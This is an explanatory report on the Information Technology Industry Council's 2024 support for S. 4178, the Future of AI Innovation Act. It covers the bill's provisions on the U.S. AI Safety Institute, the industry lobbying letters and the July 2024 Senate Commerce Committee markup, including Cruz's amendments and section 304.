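# The Information Technology Industry Council's 2024 support for the Future of AI Innovation Act

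## The AI Safety Institute and what the bill would have done

The Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) was a 2024 U.S. Senate bill. Its central provision would have given a basis in law to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a small government body that tested AI models and wrote voluntary guidelines for the companies that build them. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on July 31, 2024, but the full Senate never passed it, and it lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade association that lobbies for technology companies, was among the groups that urged Congress in 2024 to write the institute into law.

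ITI was founded in 1916. Miller (2025), testifying for ITI before the House Financial Services Committee, described it as an international association with staff on four continents that promotes "public policies and industry standards". Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Amazon and Intel among its members. *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (Flynn, 2026) puts the membership at 80 companies by June 2026, including chip designers, cloud providers, application developers and "leading frontier AI labs", which train the most capable models. A government body that tests AI models therefore matters to ITI's members in different ways, since a few build the models under test and many more sell the hardware or build products that use the models.

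### An institute without a statute

The institute grew out of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.1 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department tasks to carry out through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Within 270 days, NIST had to write guidelines for developing safe AI systems, set out procedures for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and help make testing environments available. Section 4.1 does not mention an institute. *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023), a U.S. Department of Commerce press release issued a few days later, announced that NIST would set one up to support the department's work under the order.

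NIST was well suited to voluntary work but not to anything stronger, because it is a non-regulatory agency. It develops measurement methods and technical standards, and does not license products or fine companies. For more than a century it was known mainly for the physical sciences, as Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) observed. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as the AI Safety Institute's first director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. From February 2024 the institute worked with an AI Safety Institute Consortium of companies, universities and civil society organizations, including Stanford and Meta.

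By November 2024, the AI Safety Institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and had begun testing major new models before their release, according to *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024) by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy. A national security memorandum of October 2024 made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing and required it to test at least two frontier models within 180 days.

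All of this depended on decisions by the executive branch. MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, wrote that the executive order had established the institute and that whoever won the White House in November 2024 could cancel the order. The Republican platform adopted that July promised to cancel it. The Center for AI Policy explained more precisely that the institute was the product of an administrative change inside an agency, so the department could alter its scope or abolish it without a vote in Congress. The institute could therefore be lost if a president withdrew the order that supplied its tasks or if a commerce secretary reorganized the department. President Trump revoked the order, and Baksh (2025) reported in *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST* that by February 2025 there were worries about the institute's fate. The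 department renamed the institute later that year.

If an act of Congress requires NIST to maintain an institute with a specific name and functions, a new administration that wants to abolish or change it has to persuade Congress to amend the act. The administration can still neglect the institute, appoint someone with no interest in its work, or request no money for it.

Congress normally handles a federal program in two steps. It passes an authorization, a law that establishes a body or program and defines its work, and an appropriation, a law that provides the money. Either can exist without the other. In 2024 the institute had only an appropriation. The spending legislation for fiscal year 2024 included $10 million to set it up, according to Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. S. 4178 would have given the institute a legal basis but no money. Even people who follow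 the subject closely confuse the two terms. For example, the Center for AI Policy called the same $10 million "authorized" in an article that asked Congress for an authorization.

### Section 101: the institute

Senator Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, introduced the bill on April 18, 2024 with Democrat John Hickenlooper of Colorado and Republicans Todd Young of Indiana and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. In the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI*, the sponsors presented it as a bill about American leadership in AI and promised voluntary standards, new testing facilities and prizes.

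Cantwell and Young then replaced the bill's entire text with the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2024), which the committee approved with some additions. The version reported to the full Senate in December, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), prints the struck-out April text before the new text. Section 101, which covers the institute, changed a good deal.

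| Section 101 | April 2024 text | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline to establish the institute | 1 year after enactment | 90 days after enactment |
| Place in the law | A freestanding section | A new section 22B of the NIST Act |
| Mission | Help develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI; help federal agencies adopt AI; write guidelines that promote standards, long-term advances and innovation | Help develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI |
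| Functions | 20 | 7 |
| Measurement research | Included | Absent |
| Tracking of harmful AI incidents | Included | Absent |
| Head of the institute | A director whom the head of NIST appoints | No provision |
| Gifts from private donors | Allowed | No provision |
| Confidential company material | No provision | Closed to the public and to other agencies |

The shorter deadline would have been easy for NIST to meet, since it already had an institute running, but it would have left a reluctant administration less time to delay the work.

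The substitute dropped measurement research, which was the first function on the April list. This research develops ways to measure properties such as safety, privacy or explainability so that two laboratories testing the same system get comparable answers. Although this is NIST's main work, the practical loss was probably smaller than it looks, because the substitute still has the institute "coordinating or developing metrics and methodologies" for testing AI systems. That includes cataloging the metrics that industry and academia use and testing whether they work. The drafters also changed the introduction to the list of functions from "are as follows" to "include the following", which leaves room for work that the list omits.

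The removal of incident tracking is harder to explain. Under the April text, the institute would have developed tools and guidelines for agencies to track cases of harm caused by AI systems, and coordinated the sharing of incident data with allied countries. The substitute dropped both functions without replacing them. It also dropped guidelines on privacy and other rights and on documenting datasets and models, although the sponsors' April announcement had advertised "clear transparency documentation standards". FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) records that the committee filed no written report with the bill, so there is no official explanation for any of these cuts.

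The seven functions that remained mostly concern security and technical methods. The institute would assess AI systems, using public information or information that companies volunteered. It would support red-teaming and develop "blue-teaming", the defensive counterpart, in which experts look for weak points in a system's security and help its owner fix them. It would also publish tools against attacks such as data poisoning (slipping corrupted examples into a model's training data), develop ways to detect and label synthetic images, video and text, and work with similar institutes abroad. The wording changed too, and the word "safety" appears in these functions only in the institute's name. "Safe development" became "reliable and secure development", and a duty to help industry address "risks and negative impacts" became a duty to help it address reliability.

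The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, reviewed the substitute clause by clause that autumn. Its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) objected to verbs such as "supporting" and "coordinating", and argued that the AI Safety Institute needed the capacity to run red-team tests itself. This is a fair reading of the red-teaming clause, but the line above it gives the AI Safety Institute the power to assess AI systems, which covers a lot of direct testing. The table also pointed out that nobody was named to lead the AI Safety Institute.

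It seems to have misread the staffing provision, treating a cap of 30 appointments as the size of the institute's workforce and calling the number extremely restrictive. The provision raises from 15 to 30 the number of "critical technical experts" NIST may hire under a special authority, and extends that authority to the end of 2035. The April text described these appointments as additional to the institute's ordinary employees.

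Neither version of section 101 specifies a sum of money. The Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) found that S. 4178 would cause no direct spending, meaning spending that doesn't need a yearly appropriation. It did not estimate how much Congress would have to appropriate to carry out the bill. The only dollar figure in its summary, between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year, is for a foundation to support NIST that the committee added at its July meeting. The House counterpart bill set $10 million for the institute's equivalent in fiscal year 2025, which the Future of Life Institute considered too little.

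### Testbeds, alliances, datasets and prizes

The rest of the bill would have spread AI work across several agencies. Section 102 would have created a program of testbeds, which are facilities equipped for rigorous, repeatable testing. NIST and the Department of Energy would have run the program jointly, in coordination with the National Science Foundation, and could have drawn on the computers and staff of the national laboratories, the Energy Department's large research centers. The program would have had to prioritize security, including autonomous offensive cyber capabilities and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and could have used classified facilities where necessary. Officials would also have had to consider how the tests would apply to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which might help someone create a pandemic.

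The substitute shortened the institute's deadline but extended the one here from 180 days to a year, and it added an end date seven years after enactment. A new section 104 would also have required NIST to reimburse the Energy Department for the use of the department's laboratory resources unless NIST obtained a waiver. Section 101 set aside no money, so NIST would have had to find it in its general budget or ask Congress for more.

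The April version of Section 111 would have directed the Commerce and State Departments and the White House science office to seek an alliance of like-minded governments that would harmonize AI standards and set up ways to apply "artificial intelligence safety standards" across borders. The substitute put NIST and the Energy Department in the lead. Its alliances would instead support standards work led by the private sector and encourage international bodies to adopt standards developed in the United States. Partner countries still needed advanced science and technology, sufficient protection for intellectual property, and coordinated export controls. The committee later added strict conditions on any participation by China.

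Section 121 called for the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, to report within a year on federal laws and regulations that impede AI innovation. The section's heading mentions "risks and obstacles", but the section deals almost entirely with obstacles. The April text also called for an assessment of the difficulties agencies face in enforcing those laws, which the substitute omitted. The Future of Life Institute suggested a report that also looked for places where regulation was too weak.

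The bill's last two parts dealt with public datasets and prize competitions. Under section 201, the White House science office would have listed priorities for improving government data that anyone could use to train and evaluate AI systems. It would also have picked 20 datasets to put first, favoring those that private companies were unlikely to pay for. Section 202 would have set up prize competitions, or "grand challenges", on subjects ranging from microchips and robotics to ship propulsion and the detection of fentanyl at the border. The reported text added the explainability of AI systems and the repair of obsolete government software. Winning companies had to be incorporated in the United States and have their main place of business there, and individual winners had to be citizens or permanent residents.

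In these sections, duties that would have cost money became optional. The April text said agencies "shall award grants" or create other incentives for the priority datasets, if Congress appropriated the funds. The reported version said a committee of agencies "may establish or leverage existing initiatives". It also allowed agencies to hold prize competitions or make similar investments, where the earlier text had required the president to ensure that they announced at least three within a year of the list's completion. The Commerce and Energy Departments, originally required to build a separate testbed for discovering new materials, could now choose to build it within the section 102 program.

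### A company offers its model for testing

Section 102(i) of the reported text would have directed NIST and the Energy Department to offer voluntary testing to companies that sell foundation models, which are models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Under another clause, the section would not have required anyone to disclose trade secrets or other confidential business information.

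Along with access to the model, the company provides a description of how it trained the model and the results of its own safety tests. It marks all of this confidential. The bill protects whatever the company deems confidential and gives no official the power to overrule that decision.

Only the company and "the Institute" may then see the material. Section 102 defines "the Institute" as NIST as a whole, whereas the April text defined it as the AI Safety Institute. The Energy Department is not included, even though it would run the program jointly with NIST and its laboratories house the classified testbeds. Read literally, the provision would let a scientist at a national laboratory help test the model but not open the company's confidential files. Perhaps the drafters assumed that laboratory staff would count as working for NIST, but nothing in the text establishes that. If the company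 had instead given its files directly to the AI Safety Institute under section 101, the rest of NIST would also have been shut out.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records but exempts those that another statute keeps secret, and S. 4178 would have used that exemption to protect a company's confidential content. Officials could still have released "aggregated, deidentified information" to the public, other agencies and participating companies. For example, they could have reported that four of the ten models tested had a certain flaw. The Future of Life Institute wanted the bill to define "deidentified" as referring only to the anonymizing of users' data, so that no one would read the clause as a ban on naming the models.

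If tests showed that a model gave real help to someone trying to make a virus more dangerous, NIST could tell the company, urge it to fix the problem, and use the finding in its best practices and testing standards. It could not order the company to delay the release, withdraw the model or pay a fine, because NIST had no such authority and the bill would not have added any. The Congressional Budget Office accordingly found that the bill imposed no mandates on the private sector.

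It is less clear whether NIST could warn the public about this particular model. The confidentiality clauses protect what the company hands over, but they do not obviously cover test results that NIST produces itself. However, the April text expressly allowed officials to publish reports of their findings for a general audience, and the substitute deleted that line. Because of the deletion, a cautious agency lawyer would probably advise against naming the company.

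Other parts of the government would have trouble learning the details. The Future of Life Institute accepted that a voluntary program needs confidentiality, but it wanted an exception so that the AI Safety Institute could share material relevant to national security with the Defense and Homeland Security Departments. The reported text has no such exception, but it leaves other agencies' existing powers alone. It also omits a clause in the House bill that would have barred federal and state governments from using a company's information to regulate that company. A regulator with its own legal authority could still act against the model, though it would probably have to gather the evidence itself.

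The government also had a compulsory source of information in 2024. Section 4.2 of the executive order, published in the Federal Register, told the Commerce Department to require reports, including red-team test results, from companies developing the most powerful models. Until the department set its own criteria, the threshold was a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A company whose model exceeded the threshold had to submit those results whether or not it volunteered for anything under S. 4178, but only while the order remained in force.

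## What ITI asked for and why

ITI had a settled view of AI legislation before the institute existed. On September 12, 2023, its head of policy, Rob Strayer, testified before a Senate Commerce subcommittee led by Hickenlooper and Blackburn, who both sponsored S. 4178 the following April. In *Written Testimony of Rob Strayer*, Strayer (2023) advised Congress to write new AI law only where existing law failed to cover a specific harm. He thought copyright, product liability, civil rights and other laws already covered a good deal.

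Strayer was more welcoming toward NIST. ITI's members had helped develop NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and handling the risks of AI systems. He also called for research into "measurement science", meaning better ways to test how models perform, to make risk management more concrete and objective. The bill suited ITI because it supported testing and standards without imposing duties on companies.

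### What ITI endorsed

ITI's requests to Congress in 2024 began on April 23, five days after the senators introduced S. 4178, when it joined more than 80 other organizations in asking Senate appropriators for an extra $47.7 million for NIST's research account to pay for work on AI. Two days later, the Center for Data Innovation's *Letter in Support of the “The Future of AI Innovation Act* (2024) endorsed the bill by name. That center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that is easy to confuse with ITI. No similar statement from ITI that spring has been found, and the sponsors' announcement of the bill did not quote ITI.

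On July 29, two days before the committee vote, ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit advocacy group, sent a joint letter to the leaders of the Senate Commerce and House Science Committees. ARI announced the letter in *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress to Authorize U.S* (Gastfriend, 2024). The signatories asked the committees to "prioritize authorizing" the institute but did not mention S. 4178 or any other bill.

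The bill's sponsors nevertheless counted the letter as support. The Senate Commerce Committee announced in a press release of the same day, *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*, that the signatories were "urging passage" of the Cantwell-Young bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office listed the letter under "endorsements" in *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads* (2024). This was a reasonable guess about what most signatories wanted, since ITI and ARI had timed the letter to the committee's meeting. But S. 4178 also contained testbeds, prize competitions and datasets, which the signatories had not asked for, and the committee was about to replace the bill's text. Other groups endorsed the bill explicitly, including the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which endorsed S. 4178 by number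 on the day of the vote.

ITI's first recorded endorsement of a specific bill to authorize the institute was for the House version. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists ITI among eleven endorsers, along with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and ARI. ITI first signed a document mentioning S. 4178 on October 21, when it and ARI wrote to the leaders of both chambers. They cited both bills and asked the House and Senate to agree on final legislation by the end of the year.

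| | July 29 letter | October 21 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | Leaders of two committees | Party leaders of both chambers |
| Bills named | None | S. 4178 and H.R. 9497 |
| Signatories | 49 | 66 |
| Companies among them | 20 | 38 |
| Uses of "adoption" | 6 | 0 |
| Uses of "national security" | 0 | 2 |

ITI therefore supported S. 4178 as one of two acceptable ways to authorize the institute. It did not publicly choose between them, although they differed on matters its members would have cared about, such as whether regulators could use information a company volunteered. When the sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2026, the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026) included statements from ARI, SIIA and several others, but not from ITI.

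### Trust and adoption

In July, ITI and ARI argued mainly from the needs of businesses that might buy AI. They wrote that many of these businesses saw AI's potential but held back partly because they worried about the risks of using it. They said the institute would bring together experts from industry and government to develop voluntary standards, which would make AI less risky to adopt. Strayer had made much the same argument in 2023, adding that customers who trust AI buy more of it, which gives the companies that sell it more money for research. Jason Oxman, ITI's president and chief executive, also stressed trust and adoption in the statement that Gastfriend published with the July letter.

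The only supporting figures were in a footnote. In a December 2023 survey by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, and the polling company Morning Consult, 52% of small businesses named data privacy as a barrier to adopting AI and 50% named uncertainty over regulation. These figures show that businesses were hesitant, but they are weaker evidence that the institute would have helped. A shop owner cannot use a voluntary standard to predict what a state legislature will require next year, though a company that followed one could cite it if a customer sued. The version of S. 4178 that the committee approved two days later also dropped the institute's duty to write privacy guidelines.

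ITI and ARI also reported that members of the institute's consortium had praised its work as "critical to furthering AI innovation", and the footnote cites ITI as the source. A second quotation came from SIIA, and the closing line about safety breeding trust came from the institute's own strategy document. This is not improper in a lobbying letter, but it adds little to the survey.

They had a better argument about companies outside the technology industry. A retailer or hospital chain that wants to use a chatbot usually cannot design its own benchmarks, so it either trusts the seller's tests or does without. If NIST published a sound method for testing chatbots, thousands of companies could use it, though none would have had a reason to pay for it alone. The National Retail Federation signed both letters, which suggests at least some buyers agreed.

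It is less certain how much the institute would have helped them. By late 2024 its most prominent work was testing new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon does not show whether it will give a retailer's customers the right refund policy. The general guidance such a company needs looks more like the Risk Management Framework, which NIST had finished before the institute existed.

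### Why NIST, and the privacy precedent

ITI and ARI emphasized that NIST has no regulatory authority. Companies would show an unreleased model to NIST more readily than to a regulator, but this is more a reason to keep the institute inside NIST, where it already was, than to pass a law.

Voluntary standards can become binding if a purchasing department writes them into a contract or a regulator adopts them as the test of compliance with a rule. Strayer told the Senate that ITI had encouraged the administration to explore building the Risk Management Framework into federal contracts. He also said that regulators could not apply AI rules effectively until there were specific standards for measuring and evaluating models. ITI's members therefore had a strong interest in what the standards would contain, even if nobody was yet obliged to follow them.

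The July signatories cited the NIST Privacy Framework as a precedent. This voluntary tool, which NIST developed with companies and published in 2020, helps organizations manage the privacy risks of the data they hold. One user, Esperion Therapeutics, called it a "market differentiator". Another, FairWarning, said it helped support a stable economy.

Both remarks come from a page of success stories on NIST's own website. They show that some companies valued the framework, but not how many used it or whether it made customers trust those companies more. The small businesses in the survey still named privacy as a barrier almost four years after NIST published the framework, though NIST had not written it specifically for AI.

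The precedent also weakens the case for a statute in one respect, because NIST brought companies together and published the Privacy Framework without Congress creating an institute for the work. Testing frontier models, however, takes specialized staff, a great deal of computing power and continuing relationships with the developers. ITI and ARI could have argued for a permanent body on those grounds, but in July they mentioned "capability evaluations" only in a list of the institute's work.

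### A voice, foreign rivals and certainty

The July signatories wrote that a law would ensure that companies of all sizes "continue to have a voice" in developing standards. In practice, companies took part through the consortium, which had more than 200 members and whose future was no more secure than the institute's.

The signatories also claimed that nobody was better placed than "American innovators" to say which guidelines would be necessary and practical. Developers know things about their models that outsiders can't easily learn. But they also have an interest in guidelines their products already meet, and opponents of the bill raised the possibility of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it deals with.

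In the July letter, the signatories warned that without the institute the United States risked "ceding leadership" to allies and adversaries. In the October letter, they said that other governments would "write the rules" for AI. Several governments were setting up their own institutes, but neither letter named a foreign standard that had harmed an American company or explained how one would. Strayer was more specific in his testimony. He said that an international committee on AI standards had already published several and was drafting one on how organizations should manage AI, and that American companies that sell abroad would suffer if U.S. rules departed from such standards.

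That is a real commercial concern, although a statute would have addressed it only indirectly. The institute could have brought better measurements and more expertise to the negotiations, but its ability to do so depends on its staff and budget as well as its legal status. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global* (2026), SIIA's Paul Lekas said the British institute had ten times the staff and funding of its American counterpart.

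The strongest argument that ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made was about certainty, though they made it openly only in October. They said that authorization, together with the necessary resources, would give "much needed certainty" to NIST's role. In ARI's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, Oxman urged Congress to "permanently" authorize the institute so that the country would not be "left behind." Such an authorization would not have been strictly permanent, but only another act of Congress could have undone it.

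The letter went out about two weeks before the presidential election, but the signatories did not mention the Republican promise to cancel the executive order. They needed Republican votes, so it would have been odd to present the bill as protection against a Republican president.

### From adoption to national security

The October letter was shorter than the July letter and dealt much less with customers. It did not mention the survey, the Privacy Framework or the companies without their own benchmarks. Instead, the signatories asked for an institute focused on research and on "pre-deployment testing and evaluation" of the resilience and safety of AI systems. They described this work as essential to American innovation, leadership and national security.

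Part of the reason was probably the House bill, which had appeared in the meantime. The House Science Committee summarized its purpose as American leadership in the "research, development, and evaluation" of the robustness, resilience and safety of AI systems, and ITI and ARI used very similar words. The readers were also now the leaders of the two chambers, who decide what reaches the floor and what goes into must-pass bills such as the annual defense authorization act. National security is a more useful argument there than the worries of small businesses.

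ITI partly kept its earlier theme, and Oxman still spoke of "innovation and adoption" in his October statement. ARI's president, Brad Carson, emphasized testing and called authorization the "single most important AI policy" that Congress could pass before the end of the year.

### Who signed, and what they stood to gain

The Federation of American Scientists (2024), which signed both letters, said 50 groups backed the first, but the list has 49 names, including ITI and ARI. Of those, 38 signed again in October, counting the Inclusive Abundance Initiative and Inclusive Abundance Action as one group, and 28 new signatories brought the total to 66.

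Most of the growth came from business, with 22 companies and four trade associations joining. They included Google and Anthropic, which had both already endorsed the House bill. Chipmakers such as Intel, AMD and Micron also joined, as did the defense contractors Lockheed Martin and General Dynamics Information Technology, which suited the new emphasis on security. Apple, an ITI member, signed neither letter.

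The Future of Life Institute signed the July letter but not the October one, and did not publicly explain why. Its review of the two bills that autumn shows it wanted stronger versions of both, so it may have been unwilling to ask for quick passage of either, but this is a guess. The American Civil Liberties Union and the consumer group Public Citizen signed the April request for money but neither of the letters on authorization.

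A statute would have preserved a government body that frontier model developers already knew and that could not punish them. It would also have kept the information they handed over confidential. Favorable results from a government laboratory might reassure customers more than a company's own tests. Companies that sell chips, cloud services or business software stood to gain from wider use of AI whether or not anyone tested their products.

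Some companies may also have hoped that credible national standards would discourage states from writing their own rules. Neither letter discussed state law, so there is no direct evidence that they hoped for this in 2024. ITI later sought a national framework that would override state AI laws, which Oxman urged President Trump and Congress to adopt in December 2025, according to MLex's *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'* (2025).

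Safety groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice had different reasons to sign. They cannot make a company show them a model before release, whereas the institute had obtained that access by agreement. The Center for AI Policy complained that limited resources and the lack of formal authorization were holding the institute back. A permanent institute would also have trained government staff to judge whether a model is dangerous, and any future law requiring testing would depend on such staff. Neither letter required the signatories to agree on whether binding rules should follow, so a safety group could regard S. 4178 as a first step toward such rules, while a company could support it in the hope that voluntary testing would make them unnecessary.

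### The related research bills

Congress was considering several other AI bills that would give researchers money, equipment or training. The one ITI had supported longest was the CREATE AI Act (S. 2714 in the Senate and H.R. 5077 in the House). It would have established the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power, data, software and training for researchers and students at universities, nonprofits and federally funded bodies. Its sponsors argued that only a few large companies could afford the computers needed for advanced AI research. In July 2023 ITI and 13 other organizations urged Congress to authorize the resource, noting that the computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-3 could cost as much as $4 million.

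The Office of Senator Cory Booker's *Booker, Heinrich, Young, Rounds Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill to Expand Access* lists ITI among the bill's supporters at its introduction. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023) also lists ITI as an endorser. ITI did not sign the coalition letters supporting the bill that went to Congress in November 2023, September 2024 and November 2024. It does not seem to have dropped its support, since the House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists it as an endorser of the reintroduced bill. ITI's members also had a commercial interest in the bill, because a national pool of computing power needs chips and cloud services.

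The TEST AI Act (S. 3162) overlapped with the testbed program in S. 4178. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat who later cosponsored S. 4178, introduced the TEST AI Act in October 2023. Under its final version, printed in the U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2023* (2023), NIST and the Energy Department would have run a seven-year pilot program of testbeds. The agencies would have had to develop measures of the program's success within a year of starting it and report to Congress annually from the third year.

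The pilot would have focused on AI systems that federal agencies used or were considering, whereas S. 4178 also invited companies to submit commercial foundation models. Luján's original text also called for annual assessments of how people might misuse AI and for tests to support federal oversight of it. No public statement by ITI for or against the TEST AI Act has surfaced.

The NSF AI Education Act (S. 4394 and H.R. 9402) concerned training. According to the Office of Rep. Vince Fong's *House Science, Space, and Technology Committee Unanimously Approves Rep. Vince Fong’s AI* (2024), the House version would have let the National Science Foundation award scholarships and fellowships for studying AI, especially in agriculture, manufacturing and education. It would also have created up to eight centers of excellence at community colleges and technical schools and paid for work on teaching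 AI in schools, all without authorizing new money. No ITI statement on the 2024 bill has surfaced either, but ITI endorsed its successor, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 5351, NSF AI Education Act of 2025*.

ITI supported two smaller House bills in 2024. One, described in the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9215, the Workforce for AI Trust Act*, aimed to train people to build trustworthy AI systems. The other would have had NIST catalog and evaluate how developers describe the safety, security and transparency of their systems, which was close to the work on documenting models that the Senate had cut from S. 4178 that summer. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9466, the AI Development Practices Act* (2024) lists only two endorsers for this second bill, ITI and the Center for AI Policy. The committee's lists give no reasons, so they show that ITI supported these bills but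 not how much it cared about them.

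## The committee markup of July 31, 2024

At a markup, a committee's members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The Senate Commerce Committee first scheduled S. 4178 for May 2024 but pulled it and the CREATE AI Act from that session, according to *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024), the law firm DLA Piper's account of the July meeting. Policy and scheduling issues caused more delays. On the eve of the markup, the news site Axios reported that Cantwell and the committee's senior Republican, Ted Cruz of Texas, were still negotiating over which bills to take up and how to change them.

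Cruz had filed dozens of amendments, and an industry source told Axios that they could take up hours other senators did not want to spend. One, which had no cosponsors, would have replaced all of S. 4178 with limits on federal AI policy, including a ten-year moratorium on rules drawn from Biden's executive order, the "AI Bill of Rights" (nonbinding principles that the White House published in 2022) or similar documents. It would also have required Congress to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department, and the White House to keep agencies away from certain ideas about race and sex, such as the idea that the United States is "fundamentally racist or sexist". Cruz never called the amendment up for a vote, but its language about race and sex got into the bill anyway.

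### The amendments that failed

The committee had 33 bills on its agenda on July 31. The recording published by Forbes shows the committee spent less than 20 minutes on S. 4178. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, moved to approve the bill with the Cantwell-Young substitute and a package of nine amendments. Cruz then called up three more amendments, and each failed on a roll call vote.

| Cruz's amendment | Yes | No |
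|---|---|---|
| Ban compulsory environmental or climate assessments of AI | 12 | 14 |
| Rescind the executive order on AI | 12 | 14 |
| Require Congress to approve agreements with foreign governments on regulating AI | 11 | 15 |

Cruz defended the first of the amendments by pointing out that NIST's guidance on generative AI listed environmental impacts among the risks. He said S. 4178 would let the AI Safety Institute make that guidance the standard for regulating AI, and that developers would then have to assess the environmental effects of every product. But the substitute gave the institute no power to regulate, and its section on the institute did not mention NIST's risk framework, though the April text had. A regulator could have adopted the framework with or without S. 4178.

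The committee's Democrats were not eager for such assessments either. About 25 minutes later, during debate on another bill, Ed Markey of Massachusetts proposed that NIST develop ways to measure AI's environmental effects and that companies report them voluntarily. Hickenlooper opposed even this, saying that it needed more consensus and involved agencies outside the committee's jurisdiction. Markey withdrew the amendment for lack of votes.

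All 12 Republicans who voted supported rescinding the executive order, including Young, Blackburn and Roger Wicker of Mississippi, who were sponsors of S. 4178. The three senators' votes were consistent with their support for the bill, which would have given the institute a legal basis that could outlast the order. Cantwell replied that none of the day's legislation mentioned the order apart from Cruz's amendment, though the substitute did cite it once, in a clause about sharing datasets.

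Cruz introduced his amendment on foreign agreements as a way to make sure Congress knew about them, but the text he read aloud also barred any agreement from taking effect until both chambers had passed a resolution approving it. Cantwell objected that this would hold up a deal with Japan to study testbeds for composite materials in aerospace. Her example probably fell outside the amendment, which covered only agreements on overseeing or regulating AI in the private sector. Young voted with the Democrats, the only Republican to do so on any of the three amendments.

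DLA Piper also says Cruz tried unsuccessfully to remove the institute from the bill by amendment. The recording shows no vote on that amendment, so he apparently filed it without calling it up.

### Section 304

The committee approved the nine amendments in Klobuchar's motion together with the bill, without debating them separately. One of them, by Cruz, became section 304, the most disputed part of S. 4178.

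Under the U.S. Senate's reported text, the president would have had seven days after enactment to issue a directive on AI and other automated systems, acting through the White House science office. The directive would have prohibited any agency rule, policy or guidance that would "require, recommend, promote, or encourage" any of 13 ideas. The first nine concern race and sex in general, for example that one race is superior to another or that people bear responsibility for what others of their race did in the past. The other four concern AI:

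- Developers should design AI "in an equitable way that prevents disparate impacts".
- They should modify input data to prevent disparate impacts.
- Developers and users should assess a system for disparate impact or equity before deploying it.
- Agencies should review developers' data to make sure that it fits the agency's view of bias or misinformation and does not contradict the government's positions.

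A disparate impact occurs when a rule or system harms one group more than another, whatever its designers intended. For example, an employer might buy software that ranks job applicants by their similarity to past employees, most of whom were men. The software might rank women lower even if nobody programmed it to consider sex. Under section 304, a federal agency could not have recommended that the employer check for this before using the software, or that the developer adjust the data.

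The employer could still have run the check voluntarily, because section 304 would have bound agencies, not companies. It also would not have repealed any civil rights law, including the one that lets workers sue over hiring practices with an unjustified disparate impact. But it made no exception for the agencies that enforce those laws, so it is unclear what those agencies could have told employers about AI. The directive would also have applied to NIST, which had listed the worsening of "historical, societal and systemic biases" among the risks of generative AI.

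Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a professor of data science at Brown University, wrote that the amendment would destroy Cantwell's bill. He added that it "guts" the executive order, the White House budget office's guidance to agencies and any future federal action on AI, as IT Brew reported. The claim about future action is an exaggeration, since agencies could still have worked on cybersecurity, weapons risks or the reliability of models. But he was right that the effects would have gone far beyond the institute, because Section 304 covered every federal agency and had no end date.

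Cruz did not argue for section 304 during the debate on S. 4178. Speaking about another bill later in the session, he said that the left wanted to use the administration's AI policies "to censor speech". In its platform, which MeriTalk quoted in its report on the vote, the Republican Party similarly said that the executive order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. On this view, an agency that tells developers to correct their data for bias is pushing its politics into products that millions of people use. This is a good argument against officials checking training data for approved opinions, but a poor one against testing whether hiring software turns away qualified women, which doesn't require anyone to hold a particular opinion. Section 304 would have stopped agencies from encouraging either practice.

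The Democrats had enough votes to defeat this amendment and Cruz's other three. According to IT Brew, a committee spokesperson told the news site FedScoop that Cantwell accepted the amendment rather than give Cruz "a platform to amplify divisive rhetoric and delay committee progress". The spokesperson expected "many opportunities to fix the legislation" later.

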